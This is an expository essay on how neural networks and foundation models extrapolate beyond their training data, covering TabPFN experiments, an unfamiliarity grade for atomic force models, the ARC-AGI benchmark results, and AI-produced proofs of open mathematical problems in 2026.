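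A ReLU network has a limited number of bends, so its output must eventually become linear in any direction. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that trained networks become linear almost immediately outside their training data. They also proved that the slope of very wide two-layer networks approaches a constant in any direction from the origin. Such networks therefore failed outside the training range when the true function was a quadratic, a cosine or a square root.

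They did well when the true function was linear and the training inputs lay in every direction from the origin. When one input was constant throughout training, they made errors even on linear functions. Marcus's network was also trained with one input held constant.

Xu and colleagues proposed building the nonlinear part of a task into the network or its inputs. For example, one can compute the shortest distance to a town by adding each neighboring town's shortest distance to the length of the connecting road, then taking the minimum. If the network is designed to take the minimum, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Networks with suitable designs and training data predicted well on maps with new sizes and road lengths. Building in the minimum may be unnecessary within the training range, because an ordinary network can approximate it there.

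### A circle and a logarithm

Aguilar and colleagues tested whether broad pretraining makes such help unnecessary, using TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. Given rows with known answers and some new rows, TabPFN predicts the missing answers without changing its weights, much as an LLM picks up a task from examples in the prompt. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of these models assume that the rows with known answers and the new rows come from the same distribution.

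Aguilar and colleagues broke that assumption in two tasks. In the first, the answer was sin x, with x between −π and π in the known rows and between π and 3π in the new rows. In the second, the answer was x² plus a little noise, with x between 1 and 2 in the known rows and between 2 and 10 in the new rows. The table gives the average error on the new rows as a percentage of the average size of the right answer.

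| Task | Representation | TabPFN | Ordinary network | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | x | 226.2% | 155.9% | not reported |
| sin x | (sin x, cos x) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| x² | x | 80.3% | 85.1% | not reported |
| x² | logarithms of x and the answer | 85.4% | 83.3% | 3.2% |

The pair (sin x, cos x) represents x as a point on a circle, and adding 2π to x gives the same point. For example, x = 4 lies outside the training range, which ends at 3.14, but its point (−0.76, −0.65) is also the point for x = −2.28, which is well inside the range. Every new row therefore falls among the known rows, so TabPFN no longer has to extrapolate.

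Taking logarithms does not have this effect. The known inputs now run from 0 to 0.69 and the new ones from 0.69 to 2.30. This reduces the new range from eight times the width of the known one to 2.3 times, but every new row is still outside the known range. According to Aguilar and colleagues, TabPFN's predictions stay within the range of the known answers, which end at about 4. Always answering 4 would give an error of about 90 percent, close to TabPFN's. Linear regression succeeds because log x² = 2 × log x, which is a straight line in log x. It finds a slope of about 2 between x = 1 and x = 2 and continues the line, which gives 100 at x = 10.

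The logarithms help linear regression only because they suit the function. A linear regression that takes the logarithm of the answer but not of x fits an exponential function, such as 4^(x−1). This function equals x² at x = 1 and x = 2 and stays close to it in between, but at x = 10 it gives 262,144 instead of 100. On data from x², the regression's error outside the training range was over 9,999 percent.

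The sine experiment makes TabPFN's success look more impressive than it is. One of the two new columns, sin x, is the answer, so the model only has to copy it. The test range is also the training range shifted by one full period, with 128 points in each. If both sets are evenly spaced, every test row is identical to a training row.

Another experiment by the same team avoids these weaknesses. They trained three types of network, including a transformer, to label each position in a sequence. The labels came from a random list that repeated after a fixed number of positions, so no input contained the answer. When the researchers represented each position as a point on a circle with the right period, the error beyond the training length was at most 0.2 percent. With the sinusoidal encoding common in transformers, the error was 98 to 99 percent, about as bad as guessing.

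The circle helps only if someone knows the period. Networks that had to learn the frequency usually did not find it. In a related test, a frequency 10 percent too low raised the typical error outside the training range from 0.008 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 without the circle. The error inside the training range stayed tiny, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

Pretraining can also supply a suitable bias. TimesFM, a foundation model for forecasting series of measurements, continued the sine wave without the circle, with an error of only 8.9 percent. But it also continued the polynomial as a sine wave, with an error of 99.8 percent. Pretraining had evidently biased it toward repeating patterns, which helps only when the pattern repeats.

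### Real data and exact answers

The same dependence on representation appears in real measurements. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets close to their stars to predict orbital periods, then tested them on 481 planets farther out. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period depends linearly on the logarithms of its distance from the star and the star's mass. Linear regression on these logarithms had an error of 3.8 percent on the distant planets. TabPFN's error on the close planets was 4.3 or 4.4 percent whether or not each input was a logarithm, but on the distant planets it ranged from 21 to 7,188 percent depending on that choice.

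A suitable representation can also help with images. The team trained a network to find tumors in stained tissue from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, whose stains had different colors. The network ranked an image with a tumor above one without 99.8 percent of the time for the familiar hospitals and 75 percent of the time for the new one. Converting all images to the same stain colors raised the new hospital's figure to 98 percent. The conversion also raised the share of the new hospital's images whose average color fell in the region containing 95 percent of the training images, from 29 to 95 percent. Adjusting each color's average and spread, a simpler method that uses no information about stains, worked just as well.

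TabPFN's flat predictions may depend on its version, which Aguilar and colleagues do not state. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 school math problems into tables in which a program computes the answer column, such as a price after discount and tax. Cheng, Liu and colleagues gave models the rows with the lowest answers and asked them to predict the answers for the top fifth. In most of these test rows, every input was within its training range and only the answer was outside the range seen in training.

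R² measures how well predictions follow the answers, and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always giving the average of the test answers. On a typical table, TabPFN v2 scored −1.34 and the newer v2.5 scored 0.76, so the newer version does follow trends beyond the known answers. But after rounding, only 7.8 percent of its predictions were exactly right, compared with 39.5 percent when the test rows were selected at random. Using sixteen times as many rows raised this percentage by 22.5 points for random test rows, but by only 0.4 points for the rows with the highest answers.

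The known rows usually contained enough information to find the rule. PySR, a program that searches for a formula built from simple operations, answered every test row correctly in 72 of the 100 tables, while TabPFN v2.5 did so in two. The comparison is slightly uneven because PySR received only the original inputs, while TabPFN also received dozens of derived columns that may have reduced its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues attribute TabPFN's failures to the lack of a suitable inductive bias rather than a lack of data.

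Linear methods have a similar advantage in chemistry. *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (2026) examined 23 datasets in which some test values lay outside the training range. On those values, every model's performance declined relative to that of partial least squares, a standard linear method, although a version of TabPFN was the best model overall.

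### An extrapolation grade for every atom

Scientists who cannot find a suitable representation would still benefit from a warning when a model's input is unlike its training data. Researchers have built such a warning for models that predict the forces between atoms. These models learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow, and then simulate materials much faster. Because researchers can run the slow calculation for almost any arrangement of atoms, they can measure the models' errors far from the training data.

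In *Exploring the extremes*, Bochkarev, Lysogorskiy and colleagues (2026) trained GRACE models on two datasets. The first, OMat24, is one of the largest collections of calculated arrangements. They built the second, the much smaller SMAX, by repeatedly adding arrangements that made it more varied, whether or not they resembled known materials, and then adding some stable ones. The table gives the average force error in electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), a unit of force at the atomic scale.

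| Training set | Arrangements | Error on OMat24 | Error on SMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMat24 | 118 million | 0.065 | 2.9 |
| SMAX | 1.7 million | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Training on the smaller dataset gave usable predictions on both tests, while training on the dataset 70 times its size did not. Bochkarev and colleagues caution that SMAX is a worst case, since most materials studies never involve such extreme arrangements. But the ordinary test on withheld OMat24 data showed no sign of the problem.

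*A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) adds a grade to GRACE that measures how unfamiliar each atom's surroundings are. GRACE describes an atom's surroundings with thousands of numbers, 7,194 in one version. The method scales this list to a standard magnitude, compresses it to 128 numbers by taking random weighted sums, and adds a few numbers that record the original magnitude. It then groups the training atoms of each chemical element into clusters with similar lists.

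To grade a new atom, the program finds the nearest cluster of the same element and measures the distance to its center relative to the cluster's spread in each direction. Leaving aside correlations between the numbers, which the full formula takes into account, this is

distance = √( (d₁/s₁)² + (d₂/s₂)² + … )

Here d₁ is how far the atom is from the center in the first number, and s₁ is the standard deviation of that number within the cluster. If a cluster has a standard deviation of 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, an atom that differs from the center by 2 only in the first number has a distance of 1, and one that differs by 2 only in the second has a distance of 4.

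The researchers calibrate the grade with the distances of the training atoms themselves:

threshold = median distance + 3 × 1.4826 × (median deviation from that median)

grade = distance / threshold

The factor 1.4826 converts the median deviation to a standard deviation if the distances follow a bell curve. With a median of 1.2 and a median deviation of 0.4, the threshold is about 3. The atom with a distance of 1 gets a grade of 0.3, and the atom with a distance of 4 gets 1.3. An atom with a grade above 1 is classified as outside the training data. This rule also classifies 2 to 5 percent of the training atoms as outside.

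The grade depends heavily on which internal numbers it is computed from. Without the scaling, it failed to flag atoms that were moving far apart, because an atom's description shrinks toward zero as its neighbors leave the model's range, and zero lies in the middle of the training data. The model's last hidden layer was also a poor choice. Lysogorskiy and colleagues constructed pairs of very different surroundings with practically identical values in that layer, so no distance computed from those values could distinguish them.

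### How well the grade predicts errors

In the main test, which used a model trained only on OMat24, the researchers averaged each atom's grade with those of its neighbors, because the neighbors' surroundings also affect the force on it. The grade flagged 28.9 percent of the atoms in SMAX. The mean force error was 0.123 eV/Å for unflagged atoms and 8.4 eV/Å for flagged ones, although some extreme arrangements account for much of the second figure. The threshold depends only on the training data, not on the errors. However, the researchers compared several sets of internal numbers on the same two datasets before choosing one, which makes the test slightly less independent.

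The grade also detected new mixtures of familiar elements. A model trained on molybdenum alloys with at most 25 percent tungsten made larger energy errors when the tungsten content rose above about 30 percent. The average grade of the tungsten atoms passed 1 when tungsten made up 37.5 percent of their nearest neighbors.

For a model trained on both OMat24 and SMAX, only 3.0 percent of SMAX atoms were flagged. This low share follows largely from how the researchers define the grade, because SMAX is now part of the reference data and the calibration always leaves a few percent of the reference data flagged. The low force error that Bochkarev and colleagues measured after training on SMAX is better evidence that the new data improved the model.

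The grade is much less useful for predicting errors on familiar data. Its rank correlation with the force error was 0.638 on SMAX but 0.285 on withheld OMat24 data. Nearly all the withheld atoms have low grades, so the grades vary too little to explain much of the variation in errors. In a benchmark of new crystals close to the training data, discarding the one-fifth of structures with a grade above 1 reduced the average energy error only from 17.7 to 16.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

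Disagreement among several trained models predicts error better than the grade does. For a smaller version of GRACE, disagreement among three models correlated with the force error at 0.72 on familiar data and 0.85 on SMAX, compared with 0.50 and 0.62 for the grade. But this method requires training and running three models, whereas the grade adds at most about 6 percent to the running time of a simulation.

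The grade can also guide the collection of new data. Lysogorskiy and colleagues added 200 atomic arrangements to the training data of a small aluminum model, taking them either from an ordinary simulation or from one steered toward high grades. The steered selection halved the force error on liquid aluminum, from 37.9 to 18.4 meV/Å. Below about 700 kelvin, the ordinary selection was slightly better because its examples were concentrated at those temperatures.

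### Whether language models could have such a grade

The calculation would also work for language models, because they too compute embeddings, one for each word fragment. Anyone could compute the clusters and thresholds for a model whose weights and training text are public. The calculation would have to be repeated for each model, as researchers do for each version of GRACE, because embeddings have no meaning outside the model that produces them.

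It is less clear that the distances would predict a foundation model's errors. The force on an atom depends mostly on nearby atoms, the chemical elements provide natural groups, and a slow but reliable calculation gives the right answer. For text, however, the right continuation may depend on something many pages earlier, and many requests have no single right answer. Similarity between embeddings tracked CLIP's accuracy on sketches, but removing the most similar training images lowered that accuracy only modestly.

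A language model can also use information that numerical distance doesn't capture. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on their tables, and it got 39.2 percent of the highest answers exactly right. TabPFN v2.5 got 8.9 percent on the same tables. The language model's prompt included the column names, which could suggest the formula, and an identifier for the original math problem, which may have been in its training data. An answer higher than any in the table could therefore still have been close to something the model was trained on.

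A grade of this kind might miss some failures altogether. In some of the letter problems that Zhao and colleagues used, for example, only the combination of operations was new. A useful grade would have to mark that combination as unfamiliar, even if the model's internal numbers for it barely differ from those for combinations in training.

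## Puzzles designed to be absent from the training data

Nobody can yet measure how far a request is from a language model's training data, but test designers can write problems that the data should not contain. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced 1,000 such puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. By 2025, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were publishing their models' scores on ARC-AGI tests.

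### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a high score on a task is weak evidence of a system's ability to generalize, because developers can raise the score by adding prior knowledge or training data. His example is a lookup table that pairs situations with the right actions. Given a new situation, it returns the action for the most similar stored one. With enough examples, such a table could master any video game without getting any better at generalizing.

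Chollet put the deep learning of 2019 in the same category. In his view, a deep network fits a curve through its training examples and is reliable only where those examples are dense, which is interpolation in the nearness sense. He cites OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it.

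He defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. For a single task and a fixed level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is

efficiency = generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty is low when the simplest solution to the training examples also solves the test. A system that needs ten times as much knowledge and experience to reach the same skill is a tenth as efficient. Chollet adds that the test must be new to the developers as well as to the system, since developers who know the problems can build in the answers. He allows that methods derived from deep learning may one day generalize more strongly.

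### A puzzle and its hidden relatives

Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored input and output grids, 3.3 on average, and at least one more input grid whose output is missing. The test-taker has to infer the rule and construct the missing output, getting its size and every cell right. The example below reduces one of Chollet's puzzles to a single row, with 0 for an empty cell, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

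| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 1 |
| Second example | 2 2 0 0 1 | 0 0 2 2 1 |
| Test | 1 0 0 0 2 | ? |

The red block moves toward the blue cell until they touch, so the answer is 1 2 0 0 0. The lookup table would wrongly return 0 0 0 2 1, the output of the first example, because that example's input is the closest to the test input, differing in two cells. The examples also fit the rule "move red to the right until something blocks it", which would leave the test row unchanged. Choosing "toward blue" instead requires an inductive bias that most people share.

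The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects, counting, symmetry and contact. Chollet avoided generating most of them with a program, because a developer could have reverse-engineered it. He also kept 200 of the puzzles secret. This prevents a model from memorizing their answers, but the secret puzzles may still closely resemble public ones.

### The record so far

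Scores stayed low for five years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, writes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that this remained the dominant approach for three more years. LLMs grew much larger over the same period, but those that answer without first reasoning step by step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

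In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent on one hidden set of puzzles, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much compute. The foundation first estimated that the lower-compute run cost about $20 a puzzle, and later raised that estimate.

Two redesigns followed. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds for one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the goal as well as the rules. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people:

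level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1 percent.

The next table combines figures from *ARC-AGI-3* with later ones from ARC Prize, including those in ARC Prize (2025), *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December 2026 results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Each ARC-AGI-3 cost is the total cost divided by the 55 games in the set.

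| Test | Date | System | Score on hidden set | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Program search | 20% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec. 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | $20 (first estimate) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, best contest entry | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec. 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
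| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec. 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a system by Poetiq | 54% | $30 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec. 2026 | Fields Model, best contest entry | 91.25% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar. 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sept. 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | $475 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sept. 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | $342 |
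| ARC-AGI-3 | Dec. 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 81.2% | not given |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Dec. 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 100% | not given |

### Practice on similar puzzles

The foundation itself attributes much of the progress on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 to training data that covered much of the range of possible puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent more puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this produces millions of puzzles, which may sample the possibilities so densely that the model has little left to infer at test time. The foundation believes something like this happened with both versions, whether or not developers intended it.

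Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colors. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC-AGI's color code. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI material, but it does not show how much that material contributed to the score.

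The two versions of o3 allow a rough comparison of performance with and without training on the puzzles. OpenAI trained the December 2024 version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, but says the version it released in April 2025 had no such training. The released version scored 53 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting, more than 20 points below the December version. It also used less computing, so the drop has at least two possible causes. Even so, 53 percent without training on the puzzles is far above what earlier LLMs achieved.

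Other developers have instead trained models only on the puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that starts from random weights and trains for an hour and a half on the public puzzles, including the examples (but not the answers) from the puzzles it will be tested on. It solved 44 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Faisal reports that a larger network, with 76 million parameters and also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

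A model can therefore get a moderate score without training on the web, but it may need to train on puzzles in the same format. Vakde says that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also occurs in its training puzzles. If so, that version mostly tested new combinations of familiar parts, much like a sketch of a dog for CLIP. His network solved only 7 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

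### Adapting to one puzzle at a time

The opposing explanation is that systems improved because they began to learn during the test. The best 2024 entry used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using each puzzle's own examples before the network answers. The system hides the output of one example and trains the network to predict it from the others. It also creates more examples by rotating, mirroring or recoloring the originals.

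In the one-row puzzle above, the mirror image of the first example has the input 1 0 0 0 2 and the output 1 2 0 0 0, which is the test case. Mirroring turns a case outside the training examples into one of them, as placing x on a circle did for the sine wave. This works because the rule is the same in both directions, which the developer has to assume because the examples do not establish it. Most real puzzles are harder to convert, but the practice still narrows the set of plausible rules.

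A second method does not change the model's weights. The system writes a candidate program, runs it on the examples, compares the results with the correct outputs and revises the program. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this a refinement loop and describes it as the defining theme of that year. Poetiq's system, which used such a loop with Gemini 3 Pro, had the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2 when the foundation published its 2025 results in early December.

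Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tested how far search can go without a neural network. Their program evolves short programs that compress the examples, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 each. The program has no training data, so training data cannot explain that score. But its handwritten pattern detectors are prior knowledge, and Chollet treats skill that comes from prior knowledge the same way as skill that comes from training data. Combining the program with NVARC's network raised the score to 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, so the two evidently solve partly different puzzles.

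Chollet has revised his position since 2019. In *ARC-AGI-3*, he and his colleagues credit reasoning models with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle new problems. They accept that these models can adapt to tasks farther from their training data, but only if the underlying model knows enough about the domain and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right. On this account, training has to cover chains of reasoning rather than the problems themselves.

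ARC-AGI-3 was a severe test of that account. The foundation had concluded that models could train on endless variants of public puzzles, so it published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It designed the hidden games to have different mechanics from the public ones. To check that games were novel, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

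GPT-6 Astra nevertheless solved nearly all the hidden games used to test commercial models. With OpenAI's memory features, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions even if models learned to finish the games. Astra took notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact algebraic notation that it made up as it played. When the testers let it run code, it wrote parsers, planners and search programs for each game.

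Defenders of coverage can reply that OpenAI may have trained the model on thousands of similar games. The foundation can exclude specially built systems from its official ranking, but nobody outside the company can inspect the model's training data. Defenders can also reply that code and mathematics taught the model to build and test rules in general. That is plausible, but if training on programming "covers" a game whose rules the model has never seen, coverage no longer predicts which new games the model will fail at.

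### Perception, memory and cost

Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 could also reflect difficulties that have little to do with generalization. A model might misread a picture given to it as 4,096 numbers, for example. To test this, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses, which are software around existing models, using three public games. It then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness, so it could evidently read that game's grids. In another, it scored 0 percent either way. The foundation concludes that perception is not the limiting factor, though the second game by itself provides no evidence of that.

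Slow play does not explain the early scores either. The foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as a typical person, so a model scores at least (1/5)², or 4 percent, on any level it finishes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent overall, so the levels it did not finish must carry at least 87 percent of the weight.

In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge asked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* whether the low scores would matter little once models remembered more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave a partial answer the same month. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. When OpenAI kept that reasoning and let the model condense long histories, GPT-5.6's score tripled. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first. The model and its training data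 were the same in both setups, so forgetting explains much of what looked like a failure to generalize.

The gap persists in newer models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 percent in the standard setup and 97.5 percent with Google's own memory features, according to Faisal. For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasons before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With OpenAI's memory features |
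|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With its memory intact, the model hardly needed extra reasoning. This counts against the idea that long deliberation before each move produced the result, but it is compatible with learning during the test, because the model could still accumulate observations from one move to the next.

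The table also rules out a simple link between spending and score, since the most expensive run was among the worst. Cost matters more for Chollet's definition, which concerns efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Astra's best run cost about $342 a game, whereas the foundation paid human participants about $18 for each game they completed. Astra was therefore about 19 times less efficient than people in money, although it was more efficient in actions. Neither measure accounts for what the model had already learned in training, even though the denominator of Chollet's formula consists entirely of prior knowledge and experience.

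Results on the public games deserve more caution, because the foundation has released a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying recorded human moves. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent, apparently on those games.

### What the redesigns show

The foundation describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", and it designs each new version around what current systems still cannot do. A low score at launch is therefore partly a result of how the designers choose the tasks. It shows that people can do something current models can't, but not that the models have reached a permanent limit. AI systems have also progressed faster on each version. The first remained hard for them for five years. On the second, contest entries first passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize 21 months after its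 release. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the third less than six months after its release.

This record suggests that particular kinds of system have limits, but it fits poorly with the idea of a fixed boundary around the training data. Years of additional pretraining data barely helped LLMs that answered without reasoning, and Vakde's network fell from 44 percent on one version to 7 percent on another with the same format. The large gains came with changes of method, first test-time training and reasoning, and later better memory. More data helped most when it consisted of similar puzzles, but this did not carry over to the hidden games, where the leading models of early 2026 scored below 1 percent.

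It is uncertain how much success on those games implies about other tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that tests built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. If models start with low scores and improve quickly, the dispute over coverage will remain unresolved. Developers could do more to resolve it by training the same model twice, with and without puzzles of the new kind, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings.

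## Proofs of open mathematical problems

In 2026, AI systems solved many open mathematical problems. They cannot have retrieved the proofs, because nobody had written them, whereas a model could in principle have trained on the answers to ARC-AGI puzzles, which the designers know. Whether the systems that solved the open problems still interpolated depends on what counts as being close to a proof.

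### What AI systems proved

In early August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten major problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the company's estimate that the text the model generated to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's rates. On October 6, the company released 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 percent of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27 percent. For 42 percent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. It soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

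Many, though not all, of these problems were famous. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (AI Impacts) had estimated from conjectures on Wikipedia that a notable conjecture has an even chance of being resolved within about 100 years. At that rate, about one in 300 would be resolved in six months.

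One of the October results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game has variables that each take one of k values, and constraints that each link two variables. Under each constraint, any value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. For example, let x, y and z each be 0, 1 or 2, with counting that wraps from 2 back to 0, and let the constraints be

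y = x + 1, z = y + 1, x = z

The first two constraints give z = x + 2, which contradicts the third, so no choice of values satisfies all three. The game's value is the largest fraction of constraints that any choice of values can satisfy, here 2/3.

It is easy to find out whether a game has value 1, because choosing one variable's value determines the values of the variables linked to it. The conjecture is that, for any small ε and a large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish games with a value of at least 1 − ε from games with a value of at most ε. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. According to Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018), human proofs had established NP-hardness by 2018 with 1/2 − ε in place of 1 − ε.

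Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies limits on how well many optimization problems can be approximated. One of them is Max Cut, where the goal is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8 percent of the maximum number of links, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

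Proofs in this area usually encode each value as a long string of bits, with so much redundancy that comparing a few random positions exposes most errors. The most common encoding, the long code, uses one bit for every possible yes-or-no question about the value, or 2ᵏ bits. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the conjecture for years, told Aaronson, her husband, that the AI proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. The code differs from both the long code and the known short code, and she still suspects that a more natural one would work. She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

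Another October result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the center line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region along the strip's edges. The new proof rules them out wherever the real part is above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶ this bound is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis on November 20 with internal Claude models.

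A third result is the model's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They had hoped to extend that result to fractions by finding a suitable formula that defines the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody found one. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof does not use such a formula and relies on two other new results from the same release.

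### Recombining known techniques

Defenders of the coverage explanation can argue that the model had trained on all the necessary techniques and only had to combine them. In some cases this is visibly true. A favorite trick of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace a manifold (a curved space) with an object from a different field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that this trick and two papers that use it appear in the solutions of two October problems that "could not be farther apart". The zeta function proof contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one judgment that its originality is "nothing much".

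Sauer nevertheless calls the two solutions deeply creative. He also repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. If combining known techniques counts as interpolation, most human mathematics is also interpolation.

A model that has the techniques must also choose the right ones and adapt them to the problem. If the literature contains 1,000 techniques and a proof needs five, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose them. Coverage of the techniques does not explain how the model finds the right combination. Researchers who tested CLIP on sketches of dogs would have called combining known techniques in this way compositional generalization, which sometimes worked for CLIP and sometimes failed almost completely.

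Whether a proof counts as a recombination depends on how small the parts can be. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from a short list of logical rules, so every proof it accepts recombines familiar rules. If parts can be that small, "recombination" describes all possible mathematics and can't be used to predict which problems a model will fail to solve. The description could be wrong if the parts must be established techniques, and the code in the Unique Games proof is evidence that it is sometimes wrong.

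The support sense of interpolation has a similar weakness, because mathematicians writing papers could eventually produce any correct proof, so a model interpolates whenever it is right. The nearness sense could be tested, but only if researchers choose a measure of similarity between a problem and the existing literature before they know the results. They could then check whether the 372 problems were closer to published work than the roughly 3,600 others.

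One October result counts against the cruder idea that models repeat the prevailing opinion in their training text. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. The model proved that it can, and Aaronson writes that most experts had expected the opposite.

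### Proofs and counterexamples

A narrower explanation is that models are good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can often search for and check. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who belongs to a group that advised OpenAI on the October release, examined this idea in August in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). He noted that LLMs could also prove difficult statements, but that counterexamples had settled nearly all the most famous problems they had solved by then.

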